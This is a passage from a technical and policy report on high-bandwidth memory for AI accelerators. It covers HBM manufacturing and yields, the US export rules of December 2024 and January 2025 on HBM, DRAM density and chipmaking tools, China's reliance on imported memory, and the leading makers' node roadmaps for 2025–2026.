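With one token, the H100 would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data. Arithmetic and memory transfers take equal time at about 300 tokens. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, derives the same threshold. Training on existing text usually puts thousands of tokens through each chip at once, so HBM is easily fast enough for the large multiplications. DDR5 would be the bottleneck even at 4,096 tokens.

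Other training steps have low arithmetic intensity at any batch size. Between matrix multiplications, the model rescales its results and applies simple functions to them, using only a few operations per number. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues measured how long these steps take in *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) by training BERT, an early language model, on NVIDIA's V100. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The other operations took the remaining 39%, mostly because of memory transfers.

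Programmers have since merged many of these small steps so that data makes fewer trips to memory, but *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes HBM speed as a core bottleneck for such steps on AMD's MI300X. HBM speed can also limit attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to each other, in sequences of up to roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Reinforcement learning has made memory bandwidth even more important. In this kind of training, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights. The model generates one token at a time, and the accelerator must read the weights again for each token, as in the first row of the table. Answers generated at the same time can share each read of the weights, but the accelerator must also read a separate, growing store of intermediate results for each answer.

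Iso, Mitra and colleagues found in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) that generating answers took 65–72% of each training step for a model with 8 billion weights. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts the share at 70–80%. In that study, doubling the number of processors for this stage made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Slow memory explains only part of the time spent generating answers, because many processors also sit idle until the longest answer is finished.

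Processor speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth for decades. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues estimate that over two decades, peak computing speed tripled every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold every two years. At those rates, computing speed grows 243-fold in ten years and bandwidth about 10-fold. Accelerator designers responded with faster HBM and more of it. Ma and Patterson count four HBM stacks on the V100, five on the H100 and eight on its successor, the B100.

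### How makers build a stack

HBM gets most of its speed from width. In the HBM3 generation, each data line carries up to 6.4 gigabits per second, the same as in a fast DDR5 module. The module has 64 data lines and the HBM stack has 1,024, so the stack delivers 819 GB/s instead of 51. An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many wires, so the stack has to sit right beside the processor. The process runs as follows:

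1. The maker builds DRAM dies on one of its usual nodes. It also etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon, lines them with insulator and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) will carry power and data up the stack.
2. It adds tiny solder bumps to the front of the wafer, fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down the back until the copper shows. It then adds bumps to the back. The top die needs no TSVs and stays thicker, so that it can survive later handling.
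3. On another wafer, it makes the base die, which goes at the bottom of the stack and passes signals between the processor and the DRAM.
4. It cuts up the wafers, stacks the DRAM dies on the base die and bonds them. The TSVs are about 40 micrometres (µm) apart, so the bonding machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres or less.
5. It tests the finished stack.
6. A packaging company, usually TSMC of Taiwan, mounts the stacks and the processor on an interposer, a thin layer with more than a thousand fine wires for each stack.

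Stacks fit along only two edges of the processor, because the other two edges hold its connections to the rest of the system. Designers therefore need tall stacks to get enough capacity, but the standard for HBM3 and HBM3E limits the height to 720 µm. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a stack with 12 DRAM dies and a base die. Fitting these 13 dies into 720 µm leaves an average of 55 µm for each die and the gap beneath it. A full wafer is 775 µm thick, so manufacturers grind away more than 90% of that thickness.

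Existing DRAM plants can make HBM, but they need extra machines to etch and fill the TSVs, thin the wafers and add the bumps. Patel and colleagues call the TSV tools the main bottleneck in converting a production line, which is why the industry quotes HBM capacity in TSV wafers.

### Moulded underfill and non-conductive film

HBM makers bond their dies in different ways. TrendForce notes that Samsung and Micron use thermal compression with a non-conductive film (TC-NCF). They place the film between two dies, then press and heat them so that the solder joins and the film fills the gap. They repeat this for every die.

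SK hynix used film until HBM2 and switched to mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF) for HBM2E. It stacks all the dies, then heats the whole stack so that every solder joint forms at once. It then fills the gaps with a liquid epoxy compound, which hardens. The machine doesn't press hard on each die, so it is less likely to crush the bumps. SK hynix can also add up to four times as many dummy bumps, which carry no signals but conduct heat. It reports that HBM2E shed heat 36% better than HBM2.

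Thin dies can warp during this process. For its 12-high HBM3 in 2023, SK hynix used dies 40% thinner than those in its 8-high stacks and began fixing each one in place with a short burst of heat. Hsu (2025), of TrendForce, describes this version as light compression of each die followed by one reflow for the whole stack, so it partly resembles the film method.

Most evidence favours moulded underfill over film on heat and speed. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) credits film with better heat conduction and high productivity, but it consists of live notes from a talk and contradicts both SK hynix's own article and Patel and colleagues. The bonding method doesn't determine which manufacturer succeeds, since Micron and Samsung both use film, yet Patel and colleagues report much worse yields at Samsung. They attribute much of the difficulty with HBM to the dies,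 especially to getting enough power to the top of the stack.

### How yield falls with height

A stack works only if every bond in it works. If bonds fail independently, then:

stack yield = (yield per bond)ⁿ

Here n is the number of bonds, which equals the number of DRAM dies because the lowest one is bonded to the base die.

| Yield per bond | 4 DRAM dies | 8 DRAM dies | 12 DRAM dies | 16 DRAM dies |
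|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 92% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

If 99% of bonds succeed, a maker loses 8 of every 100 8-die stacks and 11 of every 100 12-die stacks. Each failed stack also wastes all its good dies. A new maker with a 95% success rate per bond would lose almost half of its 12-die stacks.

Actual results are likely to be worse than the formula suggests. A slight tilt may be harmless in one layer but add up over twelve. Some faulty dies also pass their tests before stacking. If each of the 13 dies in a 12-high stack has a 1% chance of a hidden fault, the yield falls from 89% to 78%.

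Because of these losses, makers test each stack before mounting it next to an expensive processor. At 89% yield, only 38% of accelerators with eight untested 12-high stacks would have all eight working.

### From HBM2 to HBM3E

The table shows the main products of each generation. Some standards allow taller stacks than those the makers sold.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | DRAM dies | Capacity (GB) | DRAM node | Start of volume production |
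|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256–307 | 4 or 8 | 4 or 8 | 20 nm class (Samsung, SK hynix) | 2016 (Samsung) |
| HBM2E | 410–461 | 8 | 16 | 1y (Samsung, SK hynix) | 2020 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 8 or 12 | 16 or 24 | 1z (SK hynix, Samsung) | 2022 (SK hynix), 2023 (Samsung) |
| HBM3E | about 1,200 | 8 or 12 | 24 or 36 | 1b (SK hynix), 1β (Micron), 1a (Samsung) | Early 2024 (SK hynix, Micron), later in 2024 (Samsung) |

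Most of the bandwidths come from AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory* ("HBM3 Gen2" was Micron's original name for HBM3E). Micron confirms that it used the 1β node, and SK hynix dates HBM3 to 2022. The other nodes and Samsung's dates are commonly reported in the industry but less certain.

SK hynix and Micron both have a claim to the first HBM3E. SK hynix says it was the first to mass-produce it, in March 2024, but Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) dates the start of its own volume production to the quarter that ended in February. Micron had skipped HBM3, so it had no current-generation HBM product before HBM3E.

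HBM capacity depends closely on the DRAM node. A stack has a footprint of about 110 mm², so a die can hold more bits only if they are packed more densely. According to Patel and colleagues, SK hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 Gb/mm², which allows for a 16 Gb die. The 24 Gb die in HBM3E needs about 0.22 Gb/mm² to fit the same footprint.

A maker without a newer node can increase a stack's capacity by adding dies. SK hynix's 12-high HBM3 and Micron's 8-high HBM3E both hold 24 GB, but the HBM3 stack needs four more dies and bonds. If each bond had a 99% yield, the HBM3 stack's yield would be 89%, compared with 92% for the HBM3E stack. An older node therefore makes a large stack harder and more expensive to build, but not impossible. Bandwidth depends less directly on the node because it also depends on the base die, the TSVs and the speed of each data line.

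### Why HBM takes up more wafers

Micron said in March 2024 that HBM3E needs about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same node. It expected a higher ratio for the next generation, HBM4. S&P Global (2026) reported in June that Micron said the ratio was above three and rising.

HBM's larger dies account for much of the difference. AnandTech's *Micron Sells Out Entire HBM3E Supply for 2024, Most of 2025* attributes their size to the wide interface, and the TSVs also take up space. SK hynix's 1z DDR4 stores 0.296 Gb/mm², 1.85 times the density of its HBM3.

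In an 8-high stack, the base die adds an eighth to the silicon, and a stack yield of 92% adds another 8%. Together with the larger dies, these give a rough ratio of 1.85 × 1.125 × 1.08 = 2.25. To reach a ratio of three, the share of working dies on an HBM wafer would also have to be about a quarter lower than on a DDR5 wafer. That is plausible given the reports of low yields, although the calculation mixes figures from different generations and makers.

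An H100 accelerator's 80 GB of memory takes 40 DRAM dies of 16 Gb each. At SK hynix's density, these dies have a total area of about 4,000 mm², roughly five times that of the processor. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 700 such dies, enough for 17 accelerators at best. A million H100s would therefore take at least 57,000 DRAM wafers, not counting base dies and faulty chips.

### No such tie to flash layers

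AI companies store training data and copies of their models on flash drives, but flash is too slow to serve as an accelerator's working memory. Ma and Patterson give a read speed of 4 GB/s for a typical flash card, so matching the memory bandwidth of one H100 would take more than 800 cards. A read from flash also takes tens of microseconds, compared with less than a tenth of a microsecond from DRAM.

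Training also changes the weights at every step, often hundreds of thousands of times in one run, while a flash cell typically wears out after a few thousand writes. Adding flash layers does not solve these problems. A company limited to 128-layer flash could buy more drives, but a company without HBM would have to redesign its accelerator.

SanDisk has proposed high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson see it as suitable for models whose weights no longer change. They expect systems to also need DRAM for data that changes often.

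### Chinese accelerators and imported HBM

China did not produce HBM in volume before 2025. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT planned to start with 8-high HBM2 in the first half of that year, nine years after Samsung. Huawei was backing a separate effort at XMC, the Wuhan company from which YMTC grew, with SJSemi doing the packaging, but that effort was still producing only at research scale. Chinese accelerators with HBM therefore depended almost entirely on foreign stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910B, the best-known of these accelerators, used HBM2E.

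Until December 2024, when the United States restricted exports of HBM itself, its controls focused on processors. A Chinese designer could have a processor made in China and buy the memory from South Korea. Chinese customers could also import complete accelerators with HBM whose computing speed was below the American limits. Importing memory was convenient because the Korean makers were several generations ahead of Chinese ones.

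China had built very large supercomputers without HBM. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* describes two from 2021, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, that appear to combine 14 nm processors with DDR4. Such machines can spread their work over a huge number of chips, each with its own modest memory. An AI accelerator built that way would have the same bandwidth problem as the H100 with DDR5, and its designer would need more processors, power and networking to compensate.

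Chinese companies continued to seek foreign HBM after the restriction. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that intermediaries were shipping it to China inside processor packages, and that the buyers then melted the solder to remove the stacks.

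## The December 2024 rule on stacked memory, DRAM density and production tools

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its first limit on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. Its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), also rewrote the definition of advanced DRAM and added more memory-making machines to the control list. Companies had to comply with these parts of the rule from 31 December. BIS said that Chinese AI processors relied on imported HBM, so restricting it would slow China's attempts to make its own processors.

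### The limit on HBM

BIS defines HBM by how much data it delivers for its size:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

The limit is 2 GB/s per mm². The table uses the bandwidths in the previous section and a footprint of about 110 mm² per stack, although early HBM2 stacks were about 92 mm². GDDR7 is the memory on current graphics cards. The areas for DDR5 and GDDR7 are typical package sizes.

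| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Bandwidth density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 chip with 16 data lines | 12.8 | about 100 | 0.13 |
| GDDR7 chip | 128 | 168 | 0.76 |
| HBM2 | 256–307 | 92–110 | 2.3–3.3 |
| HBM2E | 410–461 | 110 | 3.7–4.2 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 110 | 7.4 |
| HBM3E | about 1,200 | 110 | 10.9 |

The limit falls in a wide gap between HBM and other DRAM. Even the slowest HBM2 has three times the bandwidth density of fast graphics memory, and HBM3 has more than 50 times that of DDR5. DDR5 is below the limit even if its bandwidth is divided by the area of the die alone, not the whole package. SK hynix's 1a DDR5 die measures 52.61 mm², which gives only 0.24 GB/s per mm². BIS says every HBM stack in production at the time was above the limit.

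BIS limited density rather than bandwidth so that makers couldn't avoid the control by selling smaller, slower stacks for designers to use in larger numbers. The limit also applies to DRAM that doesn't follow the industry standard for HBM, so makers can't avoid it by changing the number or speed of the data lines. Attaching the stack to a base die that only passes signals doesn't avoid the limit either.

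The formula may leave a gap, however, because an exporter must divide by the area of the package if the stack is inside one. An HBM3 stack alone in a package 21 mm on each side would score 1.9. The buyer would have to remove the stack to use it well, and BIS would probably regard such packaging as evasion, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

Exporters need a licence to send HBM to China, Macau and other places under American arms embargoes, or to companies based there that take delivery elsewhere. BIS normally refuses these licences for Chinese-owned customers and grants them for foreign-owned plants in China. The control also covers HBM from South Korea, because a foreign direct product rule applies American law to goods made abroad with American technology or tools.

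### The exception for older HBM

BIS made an exception for HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per mm². By the figures above, the exception covers the slower HBM2 but not HBM2E, the memory in Huawei's Ascend 910B. HBM2 at 307 GB/s is borderline because its density is 3.34 GB/s per mm² with a footprint of 92 mm² and 2.8 with one of 110 mm².

The conditions are meant to keep the memory out of AI processors and away from resellers:

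- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, and no Chinese parent.
- The company that designs the finished chip must buy the HBM directly.
- The exporter must ship it straight to the packaging plant, which cannot be at a site that makes advanced chips in China.
- The finished chip must stay below the American limits on AI processors, apart from cases under a temporary licence.

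An American or allied packaging company has to confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the named designer. Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the HBM stacks in them. If more than 1% are missing, the exporter must stop supplying that designer and packager until it can explain the shortfall. If it cannot, it must report the shortfall to BIS within 60 days.

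### HBM inside a processor package

The HBM limit doesn't apply to stacks already packaged with a processor. BIS instead applies its processor limits to the whole package, and those limits are based on computing speed, not memory. One score multiplies the speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers being processed. A second divides that score by the area of the processor's silicon.

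In December 2024, those limits did not cover a processor with a score just below 2,400 and more than 750 mm² of silicon. That score allows about 150 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 15% of the H100's speed. The designer could give the chip as much HBM as an H100. It would be much slower than the H100 at training on existing text, but could nearly match it when generating text for a few users at a time, because memory limits the speed of that task.

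HBM could therefore still enter China legally inside packaged processors, and the intermediaries described in the previous section shipped packages from which buyers then removed the HBM. BIS widened this route in January 2026, when it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some faster processors. According to Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, BIS now considers these licences case by case if exporters meet requirements on security, testing and production.

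### Why BIS gave up the half-pitch

BIS wanted to close two gaps in its 2022 limit on DRAM plants, which applied to a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. First, a maker could pack cells more tightly without reducing the half-pitch. A 4F² cell with a half-pitch of 18.5 nm would take up 4 × 18.5² = 1,369 nm², less than Micron's 1α cell, yet it would have been outside the limit. Second, a maker could stack older dies into HBM without falling under the limit.

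In December 2024, BIS replaced the half-pitch with two tests, either of which makes a DRAM chip "advanced":

- a cell area below 0.0019 µm²
- a memory density above 0.288 Gb/mm²

BIS calculates cell area from the wordline and bitline pitches, as teardown firms do. BIS took the numbers from an industry roadmap, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which assumes an ideal 6F² cell:

6 × (18 nm)² = 1,944 nm² = 0.00194 µm²

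Actual cells are larger, so the December limit did not cover even Samsung's 1z chip. The 2023 formula had not covered it either. BIS said it wanted to prevent workarounds without changing the controls' existing effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the figures on 16 January 2025, with compliance from 31 January. BIS acknowledged that the roadmap described a theoretical model instead of the DRAM that factories were making. A DRAM chip now counts as advanced if it has any of the following:

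- a cell area below 0.0026 µm²
- a memory density above 0.20 Gb/mm²
- more than 3,000 TSVs per die

BIS called this a clarification of what it had meant by 18 nm, but also said the change would bring previously uncontrolled DRAM plants under the rules. The new cell area limit of 2,600 nm² is 37% larger than the December figure and corresponds to a half-pitch of √(2,600 ÷ 6) = 20.8 nm under the 2023 formula. Samsung's 1x cell, at 2,592 nm², falls just below the limit. BIS does not say that it based the limit on a particular chip, but the controls now start with the generation that the industry called 18 nm.

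These are the latest figures BIS has announced. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, published in November 2026, amends the part of the regulations that contains the definition, but its summary describes changes for processors and data centres, not memory. The old measure is still used in US conditions on chip subsidies, for which eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* classes DRAM as legacy if its half-pitch is greater than 18 nm.

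### Density and TSVs

The rule calculates density by dividing capacity by the footprint of the finished package or stack, but BIS seems to have derived its limits from bare dies, which makes the test harder to apply. A cell area of 0.0026 µm² allows at most 0.385 Gb/mm² if cells cover the whole die, so a density of 0.20 Gb/mm² means that they cover 52% of it. The December figures imply 56%, and both are close to the usual share of die area, about half.

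A package is larger than its die, so a single chip's density under the rule is much lower than teardown figures suggest. A 16 Gb DDR5 die in a 100 mm² package comes to 0.16 Gb/mm², below the limit even on a recent node. Stacks are much denser. Four old 8 Gb dies in a 110 mm² HBM2 stack come to 0.29 Gb/mm², and HBM3 with 16 GB comes to 1.16. In practice, the density test mainly covers stacked memory, while the cell-area test covers advanced single chips. The December text also mistakenly required exporters to measure capacity in gigabytes for a limit in gigabits, an eightfold difference. BIS corrected that in January too.

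The TSV count also covers DRAM plants that send their dies elsewhere for stacking. Such a plant has no finished stack whose density an exporter could calculate, but its dies already contain the TSVs. When Samsung launched HBM2 in 2016, it said that each die had over 5,000 TSVs, about 36 times as many as its stacked DDR4. A threshold of 3,000 separates the two types clearly, whatever node the maker uses.

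### CXMT's 16 nm chip

CXMT's 16 nm DDR5 chip shows how much the corrections mattered. TechInsights opened one in early 2025 and found a cell area of about 0.0020 µm² and a 16 Gb die of about 67 mm², a density of 0.239 Gb/mm². The table compares the chip with each version of the American limit, assuming a 100 mm² package and no TSVs, as is normal for a single DDR5 chip.

| Test | Limit | CXMT chip | Within the controls? |
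|---|---|---|---|
| Node name, 2022 | 18 nm or less | 16 nm | Yes |
| Half-pitch formula, 2023 | 18 nm or less | 18.3 nm | No |
| Cell area, December 2024 | below 0.0019 µm² | 0.0020 µm² | No |
| Density, December 2024 | above 0.288 Gb/mm² | 0.16 Gb/mm² | No |
| Cell area, January 2025 | below 0.0026 µm² | 0.0020 µm² | Yes |
| Density, January 2025 | above 0.20 Gb/mm² | 0.16 Gb/mm² | No |
| TSVs, January 2025 | more than 3,000 per die | none | No |

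The most advanced DRAM chip that China was selling fell outside the December definition by about 5% in cell area. Using the density of the bare die would not have changed this, since 0.239 is still below the threshold of 0.288. In January, the chip's cell area alone brought it within the controls by a margin of 23%, far more than any likely measurement error.

The cell areas of CXMT's older processes can only be estimated here. If they exceed the ideal 6F² by a third, as Samsung's 1x cell does, they are about 0.0029 µm² for the 19 nm process and 0.0023 µm² for the 17 nm process. The January limit would then fall between these two areas, just as the 2022 limit fell between the nanometre figures in the processes' names.

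### Which machines make which part

BIS sorted machines by how closely it associated them with advanced chips. Machines it considered specific to advanced production need a licence for any destination in China. It put machines that older plants also use into new entries without a nationwide licence requirement, so whether they need a licence depends more on the customer and its products. Blank Rome (2024) describes the items in one of these entries as "released from stricter controls".

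The table matches the main entries to the steps of making memory. BIS names the step for most entries, but the links to capacitor drying and to masks for channel holes are based on how manufacturers build those structures.

| Step | Machine on the control list | Licence for all of China? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching DRAM capacitor holes | Etches insulators to an aspect ratio above 30, with openings under 40 nm | No |
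| Coating DRAM capacitors | Deposits insulators with k above 35 in features with an aspect ratio above 50 | No |
| Coating capacitors in future 3D DRAM | Deposits insulators with k above 40 at an aspect ratio above 200 | Yes |
| Drying tall structures such as capacitors | Cleans single wafers using supercritical carbon dioxide or sublimation | Yes |
| Depositing low-resistance metal | Deposits molybdenum or ruthenium in atomic layers, with a heated source and a hydrogen-based gas | Yes |
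| Etching TSVs | Etches silicon faster than 7 µm a minute to an aspect ratio of 10 or more, with depth varying by at most 2% | Yes |
| Revealing TSVs from the back of a wafer | Detects when the vias appear and corrects for uneven grinding | Yes |
| Measuring overlay for multipatterning | Measures to within 0.5 nm, using fast wavelength switching or equipment built into the resist-processing line | No |
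| Making thick masks for channel holes | Deposits carbon more than 2 µm thick with a density above 1.7 g/cm³ | Yes |
| Etching flash channel holes | Etches insulators to an aspect ratio above 30, with openings under 100 nm, pulsed power and fast gas valves | No |

The capacitor-etch entry covers etching for even quite old DRAM. Samsung's 1x capacitor, idealised as a cylinder 35 nm wide and 1,200 nm tall, already has an aspect ratio of 34. Unlike the 2023 entry for deep etchers, this one isn't limited to tools with pulsed power or fast gas valves, so a toolmaker can't avoid it by leaving those features out.

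The entries for capacitor insulators are aimed at later generations of DRAM. They cover materials with a higher k than the value of 25 used earlier to illustrate Samsung's 1x, and the stricter entry is for DRAM with stacked cells. But the wording may exclude strontium titanate, a leading candidate that it ought to cover. BIS's explanation refers to insulators that need two metal sources, while the legal text requires "more than two", and strontium titanate contains only two metals.

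The TSV limits restrict access to productive machines more than the ability to make TSVs. A hole 50 µm deep with an aspect ratio of 10 is 5 µm wide. An etcher takes about seven minutes to make it at 7 µm a minute, and just over eight at 6 µm a minute. The entry does not cover the slower machine, and a chipmaker could compensate for the lower speed by buying more of them. BIS says that the speed and uniformity requirements reflect the needs of high-volume production. None of the new entries covers machines that bond dies or wafers, although HBM makers need them for every layer of a stack.

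Other entries control ways of getting more out of DUV scanners, including software that corrects masks for multipatterning and equipment that raises a controlled scanner's output by more than 1%. In January, BIS extended the controls to upgrades that improve a scanner's resolution or alignment. Good DUV scanners can take a maker as far as Micron's 1β node.

### Flash and the relaxed control on etchers

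BIS kept the flash limit at 128 layers and still didn't say whether to count all gates or only those that store data. The machines that matter most for flash make channel holes, thick carbon masks and metal gates. Molybdenum could replace tungsten in the gates, where thinner layers leave less room for metal.

The December rule relaxed controls on the etchers that cut deepest. In 2023, BIS had required a licence to send them anywhere in China. It now lifted that blanket requirement because plants making older chips also used them. It did the same for ASML's less accurate immersion scanners. A Chinese plant making flash with fewer than 128 layers could benefit, provided its owner wasn't on the Entity List, as YMTC was.

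### Foreign machines

The 2022 and 2023 rules had left Chinese plants free to buy many machines made outside the United States. BIS found that the plants were buying these machines, which often contained chips made with American tools, and responded with two foreign direct product rules. One covers the most sensitive machines going to any customer in China. The other covers a much longer list of equipment going to companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List.

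A foreign machine falls under these rules if its maker used certain American technology, or if it contains a chip from a plant that uses American tools. BIS tells exporters to assume that any chip came from such a plant unless they can show otherwise. Practically every modern chipmaking machine contains a chip, so almost all of them meet this test.

BIS limited the rule's reach mainly by exempting suppliers in countries it trusted to run their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron and ASML could therefore continue to follow their own governments' rules when exporting from home. The rule had more effect on machines from places like South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan, though the conditions varied.

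### The companies listed, and CXMT's absence

A companion rule added 140 entries to the Entity List, including the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech, the Shanghai business of ACM Research, and SwaySure, a DRAM company in Shenzhen. The listings made it harder for toolmakers to buy the foreign parts they needed to build replacements for American machines. Sixteen companies received the Footnote 5 designation, which partly met exporters' earlier requests for BIS to name the plants that made advanced chips.

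BIS allowed one listed plant to keep buying older equipment if its suppliers notify the agency 45 days before a shipment, report when they install the machines and confirm every year that the plant isn't using them for advanced chips.

CXMT was not listed, even though it was China's largest DRAM maker and BIS had just named HBM as a priority. BIS gave no reason. Under the December rules alone, CXMT had considerable freedom, because its 16 nm chip was outside the definition of advanced DRAM and the broader foreign direct product rule didn't apply to the company.

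That freedom lasted until the end of January 2025, when BIS corrected the definition and extended the broader foreign direct product rule to any plant in China that makes advanced logic or DRAM, listed or not. CXMT's 16 nm production now met that description. The extension left out flash, so it didn't affect unlisted flash plants.

CXMT still had one advantage over a listed company, because suppliers could treat its older production separately. However, if a building making advanced chips is physically connected to another building, exporters must treat the two as a single plant unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives them a different opinion in writing, according to BIS slides.

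### Stockpiling and objections

Chinese companies had expected the HBM limit. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The rule did not affect the stacks they had already bought, and it gave them four more weeks between its announcement and the compliance date. BIS also let shipments already in transit on 6 January 2025 arrive without a licence until 3 February.

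China responded immediately, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and military equipment. Chinese industry associations called American chips unsafe and urged their members to buy elsewhere. Many of exporters' questions to BIS were about how to tell whether a customer or product was above the limits. BIS extended the comment period for the December rule to 14 March 2025, but by then companies had been complying with the rule for more than two months.

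### The temporary licences

BIS gave companies outside China that use Chinese factories in their supply chains temporary general licences, which let them ship certain goods without applying each time. One licence covered HBM and allowed work in China on products whose final users were elsewhere and not Chinese-owned. It also allowed HBM to go into products outside the AI controls, such as consumer electronics, for sale anywhere. Another licence let Chinese factories make less sensitive parts for American and allied toolmakers. Both were due to end on 31 December 2026.

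The licences may already have been removed. In a May 2026 copy of the regulations, the paragraph of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736* that had contained them is marked "Reserved", the usual label for an empty paragraph. A later paragraph still refers to its contents, so the copy may be faulty or the reference may have been left in by mistake. The November 2026 rule doesn't amend that part of the regulations, so it neither restores nor extends the licences.

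Without the HBM licence, companies can use the exception for stacks below 3.3 GB/s per mm² if they meet its conditions. For HBM2E and anything newer, they must apply for individual licences, which BIS normally grants to foreign-owned companies in China. Toolmakers that buy controlled parts from Chinese factories would also need individual licences, or would have to find suppliers in another country.

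## The leading makers' production and plans, 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2026, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were all shipping sixth-generation DRAM (1c or 1γ), while the American limit for Chinese plants starts at the first generation. The leading flash makers were mass-producing chips with 218 to 321 layers, compared with an American limit of 128, and had sampled or announced newer chips.

### Sixth-generation DRAM

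Micron was the first to send out samples, announcing in February 2025 that customers had received its first 1γ chips (Micron, 2025). By September, it had made its first sales to a server customer (Micron, *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). TechInsights has since found a 1γ chip in a server module rated at 6,400 million transfers per second, below the maximum of 9,200 million that Micron had advertised.

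SK hynix took longer to go from announcement to volume production. When it announced 1c in August 2024, it planned to start volume shipments in 2025, according to DIGITIMES, but TrendForce's *SK hynix 1c DRAM Reportedly to Overtake 1b as Main Process* (2026), citing Chosun Biz, puts 1c at only about 10% of the company's production in the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* examined a chip from a DDR5 module. Samsung used 1c for its HBM4, which it began mass-producing in February 2026 (Samsung, 2026). EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026) gives a target of late 2027 for Micron's next node, 1δ.

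| Maker | Node | Stage | Date | Bit density (Gb/mm²) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1c | Shipped in volume | February 2026 | – | Samsung |
| SK hynix | 1c | Shipped in volume | By early 2026 | about 0.55 (estimate) | TrendForce |
| Micron | 1γ | Shipped in volume | Second half of 2025 | about 0.57 (estimate) | Micron |
| Nanya | 1B | Shipped in volume | About 2024 | – | Industry reports |
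| Samsung | 1d | Planned | About the end of 2027 | – | TrendForce |
| SK hynix | 1d | Planned | After June 2027 | – | TrendForce |
| Micron | 1δ | Planned | Second half of 2027 | – | EconoTimes |

The two density estimates add 30% to the fifth-generation figures, because SK hynix and Micron each claim a gain of at least that much. Nanya, the largest Taiwanese DRAM maker, uses its own node names. Its 1B is its second 10 nm-class generation and is different from the Korean makers' 1b. Nanya's start date is less certain than the others.

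In the second quarter of 2026, the newest node made up about 13% of production at SK hynix, 16% at Samsung and 19% at Micron, according to Chosun Biz's sources. They expected its share to reach 34% at SK hynix and 31% at Samsung in the fourth quarter.

The 19% figure for Micron is hard to reconcile with the company's December 2025 forecast that 1γ would provide most of its bits in the second half of 2026. If the figure refers to wafers, and each 1γ wafer holds 30% more bits than the others, 1γ provided about 23% of Micron's bits in the second quarter. The actual share would be somewhat higher, because Micron's HBM wafers were on 1β and yield far fewer bits. Even so, 1γ would have had to grow very quickly to reach a majority.

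Moving to a new node modestly increases supply without a new building. If SK hynix raises 1c from 10% to 35% of its wafers in a year and 1c replaces 1b, its bit output rises by about 7%. Micron expects industry shipments to grow by just over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, so the industry also needs more wafers. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) dates Micron's first wafers from Idaho to mid-2027, its new DRAM capacity in Japan and flash capacity in Singapore to the second half of 2028, and its New York plant to 2030.

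### What changed at 1γ and 1c

The three leading makers differ most in how much EUV they use. Micron used it for only one layer in its 1γ samples, while Samsung and SK hynix planned more than five for 1c, according to TrendForce's *Micron Pioneers 1γ DDR5 Samples with Reduced EUV Use* (2025). Zuhair's *SK Hynix Reportedly Ramps 1c DRAM to Six EUV Layers* gives six layers for SK hynix. Micron combines its EUV layer with DUV multipatterning. It began making 1γ in Japan, where it had installed its first EUV scanner in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron unveils DDR5-9200 memory*.

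Micron saves money on scanners this way but needs more processing steps, each of which can lower yield. An industry source quoted by Chosun Biz thought replacing one EUV layer was manageable, but the difficulty would grow quickly beyond three layers.

EUV probably still doesn't print the finest lines in these chips. The active strips of a sixth-generation cell should have a half-pitch of about 10.5 nm, barely above the theoretical limit of 10.2 nm for a standard EUV exposure. The extra EUV layers are more likely to be contacts, landing pads and wiring, as they were at 1a.

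SK hynix kept its 1b design platform for the 1c node and introduced a new material in some EUV steps. Micron used a new generation of high-k metal gates in the circuits around the memory cells. It says its 1γ DDR5 is up to 15% faster than the 1β version and uses over 20% less power. The new gates also let Micron shrink these circuits, which take up about half of a DRAM die.

### HBM4 and HBM4E

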